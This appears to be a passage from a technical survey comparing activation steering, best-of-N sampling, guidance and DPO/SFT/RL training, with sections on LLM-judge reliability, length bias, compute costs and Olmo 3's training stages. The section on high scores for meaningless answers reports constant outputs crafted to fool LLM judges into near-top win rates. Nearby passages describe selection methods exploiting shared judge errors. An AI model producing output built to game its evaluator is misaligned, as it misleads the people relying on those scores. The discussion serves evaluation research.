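Steering can work here because the model's hidden state often already contains the information required to decide whether to call a tool. Before Qwen3 4B began its answer, a simple classifier used the final hidden state to predict whether the request needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the unmodified model called a tool in 98% of cases that didn't need one, which HeadEdit lowered to 53%.

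Steering results also vary with the model and the wording of the prompt. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares how well different methods steer a model toward a concept. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering stays reliable at a single strength chosen in advance. In a multiple-choice test on hallucination, CAA raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 58% to 84%, but a method based on principal components cut it to 28%. On Qwen2.5 7B, CAA raised accuracy by only four points.

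Small changes to the prompt sometimes weakened steering. On the score that Ding and colleagues used to choose the steering strength, CAA had raised the Llama model from 0.59 to 0.78. Adding a role-play instruction lowered the score to 0.67, removing more than half of the gain. The same instruction hardly affected CAA on Qwen, but CAA had improved Qwen's score only slightly to begin with. The benchmark compares steering methods with one another, so it does not show whether SFT or DPO would have been less affected.

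### Steering and training in mathematics

Correcting a model's habits is easier than improving its skills. Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, built steering directions from the differences between a model's activations on right and wrong answers to the same problem. They tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model, on six math benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem. The table gives average accuracy.

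| Training | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.74% | 18.86% |
| GRPO | 25.47% | 25.81% |
| GRPO, with steering during training | 30.34% | 30.85% |

Steering the untrained model added 0.12 points, while training with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO added 6.73. The paper focuses mainly on training and reports only one fixed form of inference-time steering, so another direction or strength might have done better.

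GRPO mostly made the model give right answers more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. The share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts was 39.3% before training and 42.5% after. Best-of-8 sampling from the untrained model would therefore score 39.3% with a perfect checker to pick the right answer, well above the trained model's average for a single attempt. Choosing among samples could have raised this model's score much more than steering did.

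The same directions also helped during training. For each problem, Zeng and colleagues generated eight training attempts, two without steering and two steered along each of three directions. More varied attempts are more likely to include both right and wrong answers, which GRPO needs in order to learn. Training this way raised accuracy by 4.87 points over ordinary GRPO, and the model kept the gain without steering. Random directions raised accuracy by 2.29 points, so almost half of the gain came from variety alone.

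In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tried to make a reasoning model write less without losing accuracy. Such models often stop to check their work even when the answer is already right. Vitenko used one model that describes activations in words and another that turns descriptions back into activations. At 35 points in a single solution where the reasoning model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description to predict that it would carry on instead. The average change in the reconstructed activations gave the steering direction, which VERS adds at paragraph breaks.

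Asking Qwen3-1.7B to solve problems concisely and avoid repetition worked nearly as well as VERS. On the full GSM8K test of grade-school math, VERS reduced the text the model generated by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points, while the instruction reduced it by 34.9% with no clear change in accuracy. On a subset of 322 GSM8K questions that included all the ones the model found hard, the instruction raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while VERS left it about the same. On competition problems, VERS lowered accuracy by 7 points, possibly because it suppressed checks that the model needed.

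### Training on steered answers

If steering produces better answers, a developer can use them as training data and then remove the steering. Vitenko tried this with Qwen3-8B, which solved 6,268 math problems with and without steering with VERS. He trained one SFT model on the shortest correct steered solution to each problem and another on the shortest correct unsteered solution. He also trained two DPO models on 2,477 pairs each, one with pairs from steered solutions and the other with pairs from unsteered solutions.

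| Training | Text saved | Change in accuracy | Text saved, hard problems | Change in accuracy, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, ordinary solutions | 0.2% | −0.52 | 2.1% | −0.88 |
| SFT, steered solutions | 33.2% | −0.85 | 28.7% | −1.44 |
| DPO, ordinary solutions | 8.5% | −0.12 | 7.7% | −0.25 |
| DPO, steered solutions | 9.7% | −0.40 | 9.7% | −0.50 |

SFT on steered solutions shortened the model's output about as much as steering itself, which cut length by 31.9% with the same model on other math questions. SFT on the shortest of the model's ordinary solutions had almost no effect on length. Steering therefore has an advantage over best-of-N distillation, because it supplied solutions that ordinary sampling did not.

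Steered data made little difference to DPO. SFT may have had more data, since it could use up to one solution for each of the 6,268 problems. Vitenko found the same pattern with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, although DPO saved more, between 15% and 25%. Each model had a single training run, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

### How fine-tuning affects later steering

Fine-tuning can make a model harder to redirect with a prompt. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favor one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. Each training question described an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, one favoring each side. The researchers then asked the models new questions, sometimes with an instruction to answer from a particular side. They counted a model as steerable on a question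 only if it could follow instructions for both sides.

The models were highly steerable before training. SFT quickly made them choose the trained side on nearly all new questions when they had no instruction. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side on request. When they failed to do so on multiple-choice questions, they gave the trained side's answer whichever side they were asked to take. This loss of steerability extended to topics absent from training and, later in training, to answers in the models' own words. The researchers tested SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. The loss also occurred with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and with RLHF on Llama 3.1, and was larger when the KL penalty was weaker.

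A model might fail in this way because it refuses to give the other side's answer or because it can no longer identify it. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked the models which of the two actions matched it. The models' ability to do this usually fell along with their steerability, and refusal accounted for only a small share of the failures. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama models on these recognition questions alone. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept the preference they had acquired in training. The recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, though, so some of the improvement may come from transfer between similar tasks.

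The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided. Ordinary SFT and DPO datasets mix many aims, and much of their data rewards following instructions, so the loss in a typical assistant could be far smaller. But the experiment suggests that training can make a model less able to take discouraged views when prompted, which a comparison of default answers would miss. Developers who expect to adapt a model to different users by prompting should test for this.

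Activation steering may be more robust to fine-tuning. He and colleagues applied HeadEdit to their DPO models, using the directions and settings chosen before DPO, and accuracy rose in six of the nine cases. For Qwen's tool use, HeadEdit cut unnecessary calls from 92.8% to 43.1%, but the share of necessary calls the model made also fell, from 99.6% to 73.8%. DPO and HeadEdit both pushed the models toward the same behavior in these tests. Neither study included the harder test of steering a model's activations back toward a view that training had suppressed.

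## What a win rate can and cannot show

Most comparisons so far use a language model to judge which answer is better. Such judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, which is enough to detect large differences between methods. They are less reliable for small differences and tend to overrate answers that a similar model has selected or guided.

### Agreement with people

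Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments of Reddit summaries against those of human volunteers. Each comparison paired a summary from PPO at temperature 0 with one from DPO or the SFT model, both at temperature 0.25, or from PPO at temperature 1, which writes much worse summaries. GPT-4 judged using two prompts, a simple one and one that also mentioned conciseness.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
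|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, conciseness prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement of people with GPT-4, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement of people with GPT-4, conciseness prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

When one summary was clearly worse, people agreed with each other 87% of the time. When they compared DPO and PPO summaries, they agreed only 65% of the time, and chance would give 50%. GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% to 70% of those comparisons and could hardly have done better.

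The simple prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the conciseness prompt, but its win rate for DPO was further from the win rate from human judgments. This can happen because errors that favor one method offset errors that favor the other. Assuming no ties, the simple prompt wrongly favored PPO in about 20% of comparisons and DPO in about 10%, while the conciseness prompt wrongly favored PPO in about 18% and DPO in about 15%. A judge can therefore disagree with people on a third of pairs and still produce nearly the right win rate, provided that its errors favor both methods about equally.

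GPT-4 gave the SFT model a win rate 11 to 16 points lower than people did. Against the same opponent, DPO's win rate was 20 to 22 points higher than SFT's when GPT-4 judged and 15 points higher when people judged. The human figures come from 272 responses for DPO and 122 for SFT, so the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, and GPT-4 may not have exaggerated DPO's advantage.

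Newer judges show a similar pattern. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model agreed with individual experts about research reports 68% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 58% of the time, though on only ten pairs of reports. *MindTailor* (2026) had three models judge emotional-support replies. Any two of them agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons, or 82% to 91% when neither called a tie. For people, it cites agreement of 63%, or 81% without ties, from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. Automatic judges may agree with one another because they have similar preferences, so a second one is a less independent check than a second person would be.

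Language-model judges agree less with humans when judging takes expertise. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave language models the same comparisons of medical answers as clinical specialists. The models generally picked the same best system as the specialists, but they ranked the others differently and reported larger differences between systems. Even for the two best-aligned judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, the average correlations with the specialists' rankings were only 0.47 and 0.27. Combining several judges gave an average correlation of −0.07.

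A small number of human labels can correct the win rate from a biased judge. If a judge recognizes 85% of a method's true wins but mistakes 30% of its true losses for wins, a method that really wins half the time appears to win 0.85 × 50% + 0.30 × 50% = 57.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a bias of this kind when GPT-4o mini judged Claude 4 Opus. Solving the equation for the true win rate gave estimates too imprecise to use, but methods that combine the judge's verdicts on every prompt with human labels on a few gave intervals about a third as wide. The simplest of these methods subtracts the judge's error on the labeled prompts from its overall win rate. If the judge's win rate is 60% overall, and 62% on labeled prompts where the human win rate is 55%, the estimate is 60 − 7 = 53%. Error rates varied with the judge and the models compared, so each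 comparison needs its own labels.

### Longer answers and the length correction

AlpacaEval compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the length of answers easily changes the result. They prompted the same models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible.

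| Model and measure | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

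$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\text{model} + \phi\,\tanh\big(\Delta/s\big) + \text{prompt}\Big)$$

The model term measures how good the model is overall, and the prompt term adjusts for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so a very long answer gets little more credit than a moderately long one. The adjusted win rate is the average of the win probabilities that the fitted regression predicts with the length term set to zero.

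For example, suppose the model and prompt terms add up to 0.3, φ is 0.66, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the other answer. The length term is then 0.5, and the predicted chance of winning is 69%, compared with 57% without the length term.

Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the ranking, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from longer answers.

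The correction is only partial, since Claude 2.1's score still rises by 12 points between the concise and detailed versions, compared with 15 before the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the length-controlled win rate of one DPO-trained model between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length. Some long answers are better because they contain more useful information, and the regression can't distinguish that from padding. The two win rates can rank methods differently, as in the Tülu 2 comparison, so papers should report both along with the average length.

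### High scores for meaningless answers

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", which return the same text for every question. Constant answers that praised themselves won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, but one built to confuse the judge got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The length correction raised this from 76.9% because the text was short. The best verified score of any real model was 57.5%. The constant answer built to confuse the judge also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

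Nobody suspects the papers compared here of using such text, which was found through a deliberate search against GPT-4. But best-of-N and token-by-token guidance also search for text that a model scores highly. If that model shares the judge's weaknesses, these methods can find answers that exploit both models without anyone intending it.

### When the judge resembles the selector

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and each varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 samples then scores about 2.5 points above average. Only half of that gain is quality, because picking the highest score favors positive errors as much as good answers. If the same reward model judges the result, the measured gain is the full 2.5. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the reward model's, the measured gain is 1.25, which is the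 true gain in quality. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, the measured gain is about 1.9.

Every method that uses a reward model has this problem to some extent, including PPO, and DPO when a reward model labels its training pairs. Inference-time methods are especially prone to it because they apply the reward model to the same answers that the judge will see. A trained model can exploit only errors that follow a pattern it learned from other prompts.

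The best evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have many automatic metrics to compare. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text and used a metric to choose one. With some metrics, they scored each translation directly and kept the best, which is best-of-128 sampling. With others, they compared each translation with the remaining samples and kept the one closest to them on average.

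Choosing translations with a metric called MetricX improved their MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66, where lower is better. Their score on another neural metric, XCOMET-XXL, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but their score on chrF, which counts matching character sequences, fell from 57.2 to 50.3. Human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, and by their ratings, selection with a single metric was no better than greedy decoding. Evaluating with a different neural metric would have hidden this failure. Choosing the translation with the best average rank across several metrics did beat greedy decoding in the human ratings. Earlier human evaluations had favored selection with a single metric, so the result may depend on the translation model and the languages.

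Code allows a stricter test because programs either pass their tests or fail. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had judges from several model families choose among 16 programs per problem, using the same 1,920 programs each time. The judges overrated or underrated the selected programs depending on whether their instructions were strict or lenient, not on whether the programs worked. Changing the judge's model family was therefore not enough to remove the error. Asking judges to commit to their own solutions first helped every judge that could solve the problems, but it hurt a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that could not.

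Judges also favor text from models like themselves. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. A high self-score can reflect real quality, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends measuring this bias against trusted reference judgments. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores and the similarity of the judged model's behavior to its own. A relationship remained after controlling for accuracy, so quality doesn't fully explain the preference.

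This kind of bias can help training methods too. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can inflate the scores of a model trained on data from a model related to the judge. Many of the DPO models in these comparisons were trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, and GPT-4 then judged their outputs. The same is true of GenARM's guide in the Tülu 2 experiment, so the bias should partly cancel there, but it would not cancel in a comparison with a prompting method that uses no such data.

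Few alignment papers have repeated a comparison with a different judge. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared online DPO with P3O, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from the difference between two rewards. Online DPO won 49.5% of comparisons when judged by the reward model used for training, but 45.4% when judged by GPT-4. Wu and colleagues suspect that its answers were worse because it had moved further from the SFT model. The gap between the reward model's and GPT-4's results was much larger in one test of alignment-aware decoding on the Nectar data, where the two judges picked different winners.

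The choice of judge matters less when nobody has optimized against any of the candidate judges. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), pairwise judgments predicted new models' abilities about equally well with any of three strong models as the judge. Switching judges changed the squared error by a median of 0.30, compared with a difference of 0.78 between pairwise judging and scoring answers one at a time. A strong judge unrelated to the reward model is therefore a reasonable choice, with human judgments on some of the prompts as a check.

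### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both methods should use the same preference data. A downloaded reward model may have been trained on far more comparisons than the DPO model, in which case a win for the inference-time method may be due to the extra data.

A comparison that uses the same data for both methods can still be unfair if only one has a reward model. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own method in *DDO-RM*. The method uses a reward model's scores to shift a language model's probabilities toward the better of several candidate answers. With a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, it ranked held-out pairs correctly 56.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for DPO. The researchers call this result preliminary and say that DPO is not the fairest baseline, because it uses no reward model. They recommend comparing their method with PPO, using the same reward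 model, prompts and number of generated answers.

That argument also applies to best-of-N and guidance. If best-of-16 beats offline DPO, it could be because best-of-16 intervenes at inference or just because it has a reward model to score new answers. Comparing it with a PPO or online DPO run that uses the same reward model would separate the two explanations. Offline DPO is still a useful baseline for a developer who has preference pairs and must decide whether to train a reward model.

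The reward model also needs to be tested on the task it performs. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores over 5,000 prompts. When it picked the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. A judge that gives every answer to an easy question a 9 and every answer to a hard one a 4 can look accurate even if it cannot choose between two answers to the same question. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge's scores tied on 67% of pairs. In a best-of-2 test, having the judge compare the two answers directly instead of scoring each one raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

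A selector's accuracy on pairs can overstate how well it chooses among many responses. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate when they had to pick a correct run from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. A weak best-of-N result may therefore be due more to the reward model than to sampling.

Tuning effort is harder to equalize, and few papers report it fully. Suppose researchers try ten guidance strengths on the test prompts but train DPO only once. If all ten settings were equally good and each measured win rate had an independent error of 3 points, the best of them would look about 4.6 points better than it is. Choosing settings on separate prompts removes this bias, but trying more settings still gives a better chance of finding one that really works. A fair test would tune DPO with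 a similar search over β, learning rate and stopping point.

The methods use different amounts of compute per answer by design, so researchers should show results at more than one compute budget. A single DPO answer and the best of 16 SFT answers are both sensible options, but a developer who has enough compute for 16 answers could also draw them from the DPO model. Researchers should also report average answer length with every result, since one measure may favor longer answers and another shorter ones.

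### Accuracy, safety, diversity and retained skills

Even a fair win rate only measures which answers a judge prefers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested what this leaves out. They made the same kind of change to every answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, then measured how much the model's Arena-Hard score fell.

| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
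|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, with no synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A method could raise an assistant's win rate by making it more polished, even if it also made it less accurate. Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to rate responses on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall score. Style correlated almost perfectly with the overall score (0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety.

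Judges' safety ratings are their own assessments. When Feuer and colleagues measured safety using benchmarks with known answers, they found no correlation between safety and judges' preferences. Human preferences can also conflict with safety. DPO training on Chatbot Arena votes cut Tülu 2's safety score by more than a third.

Besides repeating wording, a model might give every user nearly the same story or advice, and a win rate based on one answer per prompt cannot detect this. Zheng and colleagues' null model is the extreme case, since it gave a single answer to all 805 prompts and received a top score. Detecting such low diversity requires collecting several answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they differ.

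Skills can also decline without the win rate showing it, as when online DPO on chat data alone lowered the math accuracy of Lanchantin and colleagues' model by 12 points. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard had a correlation of only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Human votes on Chatbot Arena had only somewhat higher correlations with the two collections, 0.65 and 0.68, so replacing the automatic judge with people would not solve the problem. On Feuer and colleagues' own collection of knowledge, instruction-following and safety tests, the amount and variety of SFT data were the best predictors of improvement. SFT may therefore contribute more than one would infer from its low win rates against DPO.

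## Costs, and what model developers do in practice

DPO takes one training run and needs no extra compute when the model answers. Best-of-N sampling and token-by-token guidance use extra compute for every request, so training uses less in total once a model has answered enough of them. For best-of-16, that can happen after some tens of thousands of requests. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), which has published unusually detailed accounts of how it builds its models, uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

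### The cost of each answer

Best-of-16 generates 16 answers and shows the user one. Scoring the answers takes less compute than generating them, because the reward model processes a finished answer in one pass, while the language model needs a pass for every token it generates. A server can generate the 16 answers in parallel, so the user need not wait 16 times as long, but the language model still does about 16 times as much computation as it would for one answer.

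Guidance runs a second model at every token. The computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a guide as large as the main model doubles the computation, while a 7-billion-parameter guide adds about a tenth if the main model has 70 billion parameters. Both models also have to fit in memory at once.

Some guidance methods need far more computation than this. Xu and colleagues measured how long GenARM and three earlier methods took to generate 128 tokens on a single workstation graphics processor (GPU), with 7-billion-parameter language and reward models.

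| Method | Time | Compared with GenARM |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 7.28 s | 1.0 |
| ARGS | 7.74 s | 1.1 |
| CARDS | 87.09 s | 12.0 |
| Transfer-Q | 130.53 s | 17.9 |

If GenARM's guide doubles the computation, the unguided model would take about 3.6 seconds per answer, or about 58 seconds for 16 answers generated in sequence. CARDS and Transfer-Q both take longer than 58 seconds, and both did worse than DPO in the same paper.

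One way to reduce the cost of sampling is to have a small model write most of the candidates. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, apply this to reasoning problems, one step of the solution at a time. The small model writes several versions of the next step. The large model then computes how likely it would have been to write each version, which takes a single pass because the text already exists. Each version *y* gets the score

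$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term adjusts the score for the difference between how likely the large and small models are to write a step. With β = 0.1, a step with a reward of 0.8 scores 0.73 if the large model is half as likely to write it as the small one, and 0.57 if it is a tenth as likely. The method picks a version at random, strongly favoring high scores, and keeps it if its score passes a threshold. If not, the large model writes its own versions and the method chooses among those.

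Choosing among enough candidates from the small model provably approximates the large model's tilted distribution, but the bound is very loose. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, it guarantees a result within 1 nat of that distribution only with hundreds of millions of candidates per step.

The experiments are more encouraging. Geuter and colleagues tested their method on math and science benchmarks with two pairs of Qwen models, one of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and the other of 1.7 and 14 billion. It was more accurate than sampling from the small model alone, and in some settings more accurate than sampling from the large model alone. It also reduced waiting time by up to 28% compared with the large model. But each model ran on its own GPU, so the method needed three GPUs, while the large model and a reward model would need two. Even with the largest reduction in waiting time,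 it would use about 8% more GPU time. The method may therefore save users' time without saving the developer money. The benchmark questions have checkable answers, so it is unclear how the method would affect win rates in chat.

### When training becomes cheaper

The number of requests after which DPO is cheaper is

$$\text{requests}=\frac{\text{cost of DPO training}-\text{cost of training the reward model or guide}}{\text{extra cost per answer}}$$

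The best public cost figures are for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final DPO run for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model took 225 GPU-hours on H100 data-center GPUs. That comes to $450 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses for its own estimate.

According to the same accounts, reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter Think model used about 8.7 billion tokens, which took 4,880 GPU-hours to generate, or about 1.8 million tokens per GPU-hour. For a 500-token answer, best-of-16 generates 7,500 extra tokens, which takes roughly 15 seconds of GPU time and costs roughly 0.8 cents. At that rate, the DPO run pays for itself after about 53,000 requests.

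This assumes that the developer can download a suitable reward model. Training one of the same size as the DPO model on the same pairs should take about three-quarters as much computation as the DPO run, because a training pass takes about three times as much computation as a reading pass, and DPO also needs a reading pass through the reference model. The table applies this estimate to guides too, and leaves out the small amount of computation needed for scoring.

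| Alternative to DPO | Extra GPU time per answer | Requests until DPO is cheaper, downloaded scorer | Requests until DPO is cheaper, newly trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 3 s | 270,000 | 67,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 15 s | 53,000 | 13,000 |
| Guidance, equal-sized guide | 1 s | 800,000 | 200,000 |

A service with a million requests a day would reach 53,000 requests in a little over an hour. A research group answering the 805 AlpacaEval prompts would use under four GPU-hours on best-of-16's extra samples, so DPO would take more compute for that group. The count starts again whenever preferences change and the developer has to retrain.

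Guidance looks best when a small guide steers a large model. DPO for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model took 775 GPU-hours. A 7-billion-parameter guide would take around 170 GPU-hours to train and add the same one second per answer, so DPO would use less total compute only after about two million requests.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. A server built for short chat answers may generate text several times faster than Ai2's training system did, and that system also generated some answers that training discarded. Both factors would raise the break-even point. If generation were ten times as fast, best-of-16 would break even with DPO at 530,000 requests. Measuring energy instead of GPU time lowers the original estimate to about 29,000 requests, because GPUs draw roughly half as much power during DPO as when they generate text.

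The largest uncertainty is how much tuning to count. Morrison and colleagues report 67,269 GPU-hours for all DPO work on Olmo 3, about 35 times the 1,947 used for the four final runs. Multiplying the compute for the 7-billion-parameter run by the same factor would raise the break-even point for best-of-16 with a downloaded reward model to nearly two million requests. But a developer who trains a reward model or guide would have to tune that as well.

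Developers with narrower aims can spend much less than Ai2 did. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* compares methods for training models to analyze pairs of texts.

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that a three-epoch LoRA run on a single H100 takes 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 hours for DPO. The roughly threefold difference is plausible because DPO trains on two answers per prompt and also runs the reference model on both. Thorough tuning takes far more compute than a single run. The experiments in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) used 1,578 GPU-hours to train 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with DPO and another 500 to evaluate them.

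### What each training stage added to Olmo 3

Olmo 3 includes Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In the last stage, programs check answers to math, coding and instruction-following tasks, and a language model scores chat answers. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Think model after each stage. They later ran the reinforcement learning for another three weeks and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

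| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning (3.0) | Longer reinforcement learning (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
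| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO produced the largest gains in programming and chat, while reinforcement learning did most for instruction following and safety. The longer run returned the AlpacaEval chat score to exactly its level after SFT. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have stopped after DPO and missed large improvements in other areas. The 7-billion-parameter Think model's AlpacaEval score, by contrast, rose from 43.9 to 50.6 with DPO and then to 52.1 with reinforcement learning.

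Ettinger and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO on the same preferred answers. For each prompt, they took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on the preferred answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. They suspect that the preferred answers were weaker than the model's earlier SFT data, so the model gained nothing from copying them but could still learn from how they differed from much worse answers.

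Ai2 made pairs differently for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, using a language model to judge answers from a varied pool of models. It could not fill such a pool for Olmo 3 Think because too few open models showed their reasoning. Ai2 trained the Instruct models on both kinds of pairs.

To see whether DPO was worth keeping before reinforcement learning, the researchers tried the 7-billion-parameter model with and without each stage.

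| Training | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The full sequence scored highest. On this average, reinforcement learning added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 without it, so the gains from the two stages were mostly additive. The paper, however, describes the gains from reinforcement learning as greater after DPO. Each score comes from one evaluation run.

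Costs differ much more than scores. The table gives GPU-hours for the final runs, from Morrison and colleagues.

| Stage | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct | 7B Think | 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 167 | 647 | 2,409 | 18,070 |
| DPO | 225 | 775 | 286 | 661 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,777 | 5,706 | 9,760 | 95,900 |

The Instruct models also build on the Think models' SFT. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, reinforcement learning cost 145 times as much as DPO, mostly because the model had to generate many answers averaging over 10,000 tokens each.

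DPO's low figures exclude the compute used to make the preference pairs. Ai2 used 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer, with less powerful chips, to generate and filter data for all three stages.

Ettinger and colleagues tuned the amount of DPO data because stopping early mattered for performance, which is relevant to the earlier findings about over-optimization. They also dropped the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which they call common practice, and saw no over-optimization. This may be partly because rewards from programs that check answers are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Without the penalty, their final stage no longer uses the objective from which DPO was derived.

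Other open developers have used fewer stages. Ettinger and colleagues note that OpenThoughts3 and s1, two open reasoning projects, used only SFT, and that SmolLM3, a small open model, used SFT and DPO without reinforcement learning.

A published recipe shows that a method worked for its developer, but it rarely shows how well the alternatives would have worked. Ai2 made several of its choices because of cost and time. The team reused the smaller model's reinforcement learning data for the larger one, chose DPO prompts for the Think models through cheaper experiments on models that answer directly, and ended the longest training run while scores were still rising. The comparison of SFT and DPO on the same answers is unusual because it includes results for an option that the developer rejected. The stage-by-stage results for the Think models do not include best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model,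 so they cannot show whether sampling would have matched DPO.

Product needs matter too. Ettinger and colleagues wanted the Instruct models to reply quickly and briefly, so they prioritized efficiency at inference over gains from extra computation. Generating sixteen samples per request would work against that aim. The Think models instead trade efficiency for those gains. One 10,000-token answer contains as many tokens as twenty 500-token answers, so a single long chain of reasoning can use more tokens than best-of-16 with short answers.

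### Training a model for best-of-N

There is little public evidence on the commercial use of best-of-N. Users of a commercial assistant see only the answer it returns, so they cannot tell how many it sampled. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues at Google (2024) write that developers rarely use an aligned model without some further procedure at inference, and that best-of-N is a common one. However, they don't report how many answers any product samples, and their list of procedures also includes step-by-step reasoning, which needs only one answer.

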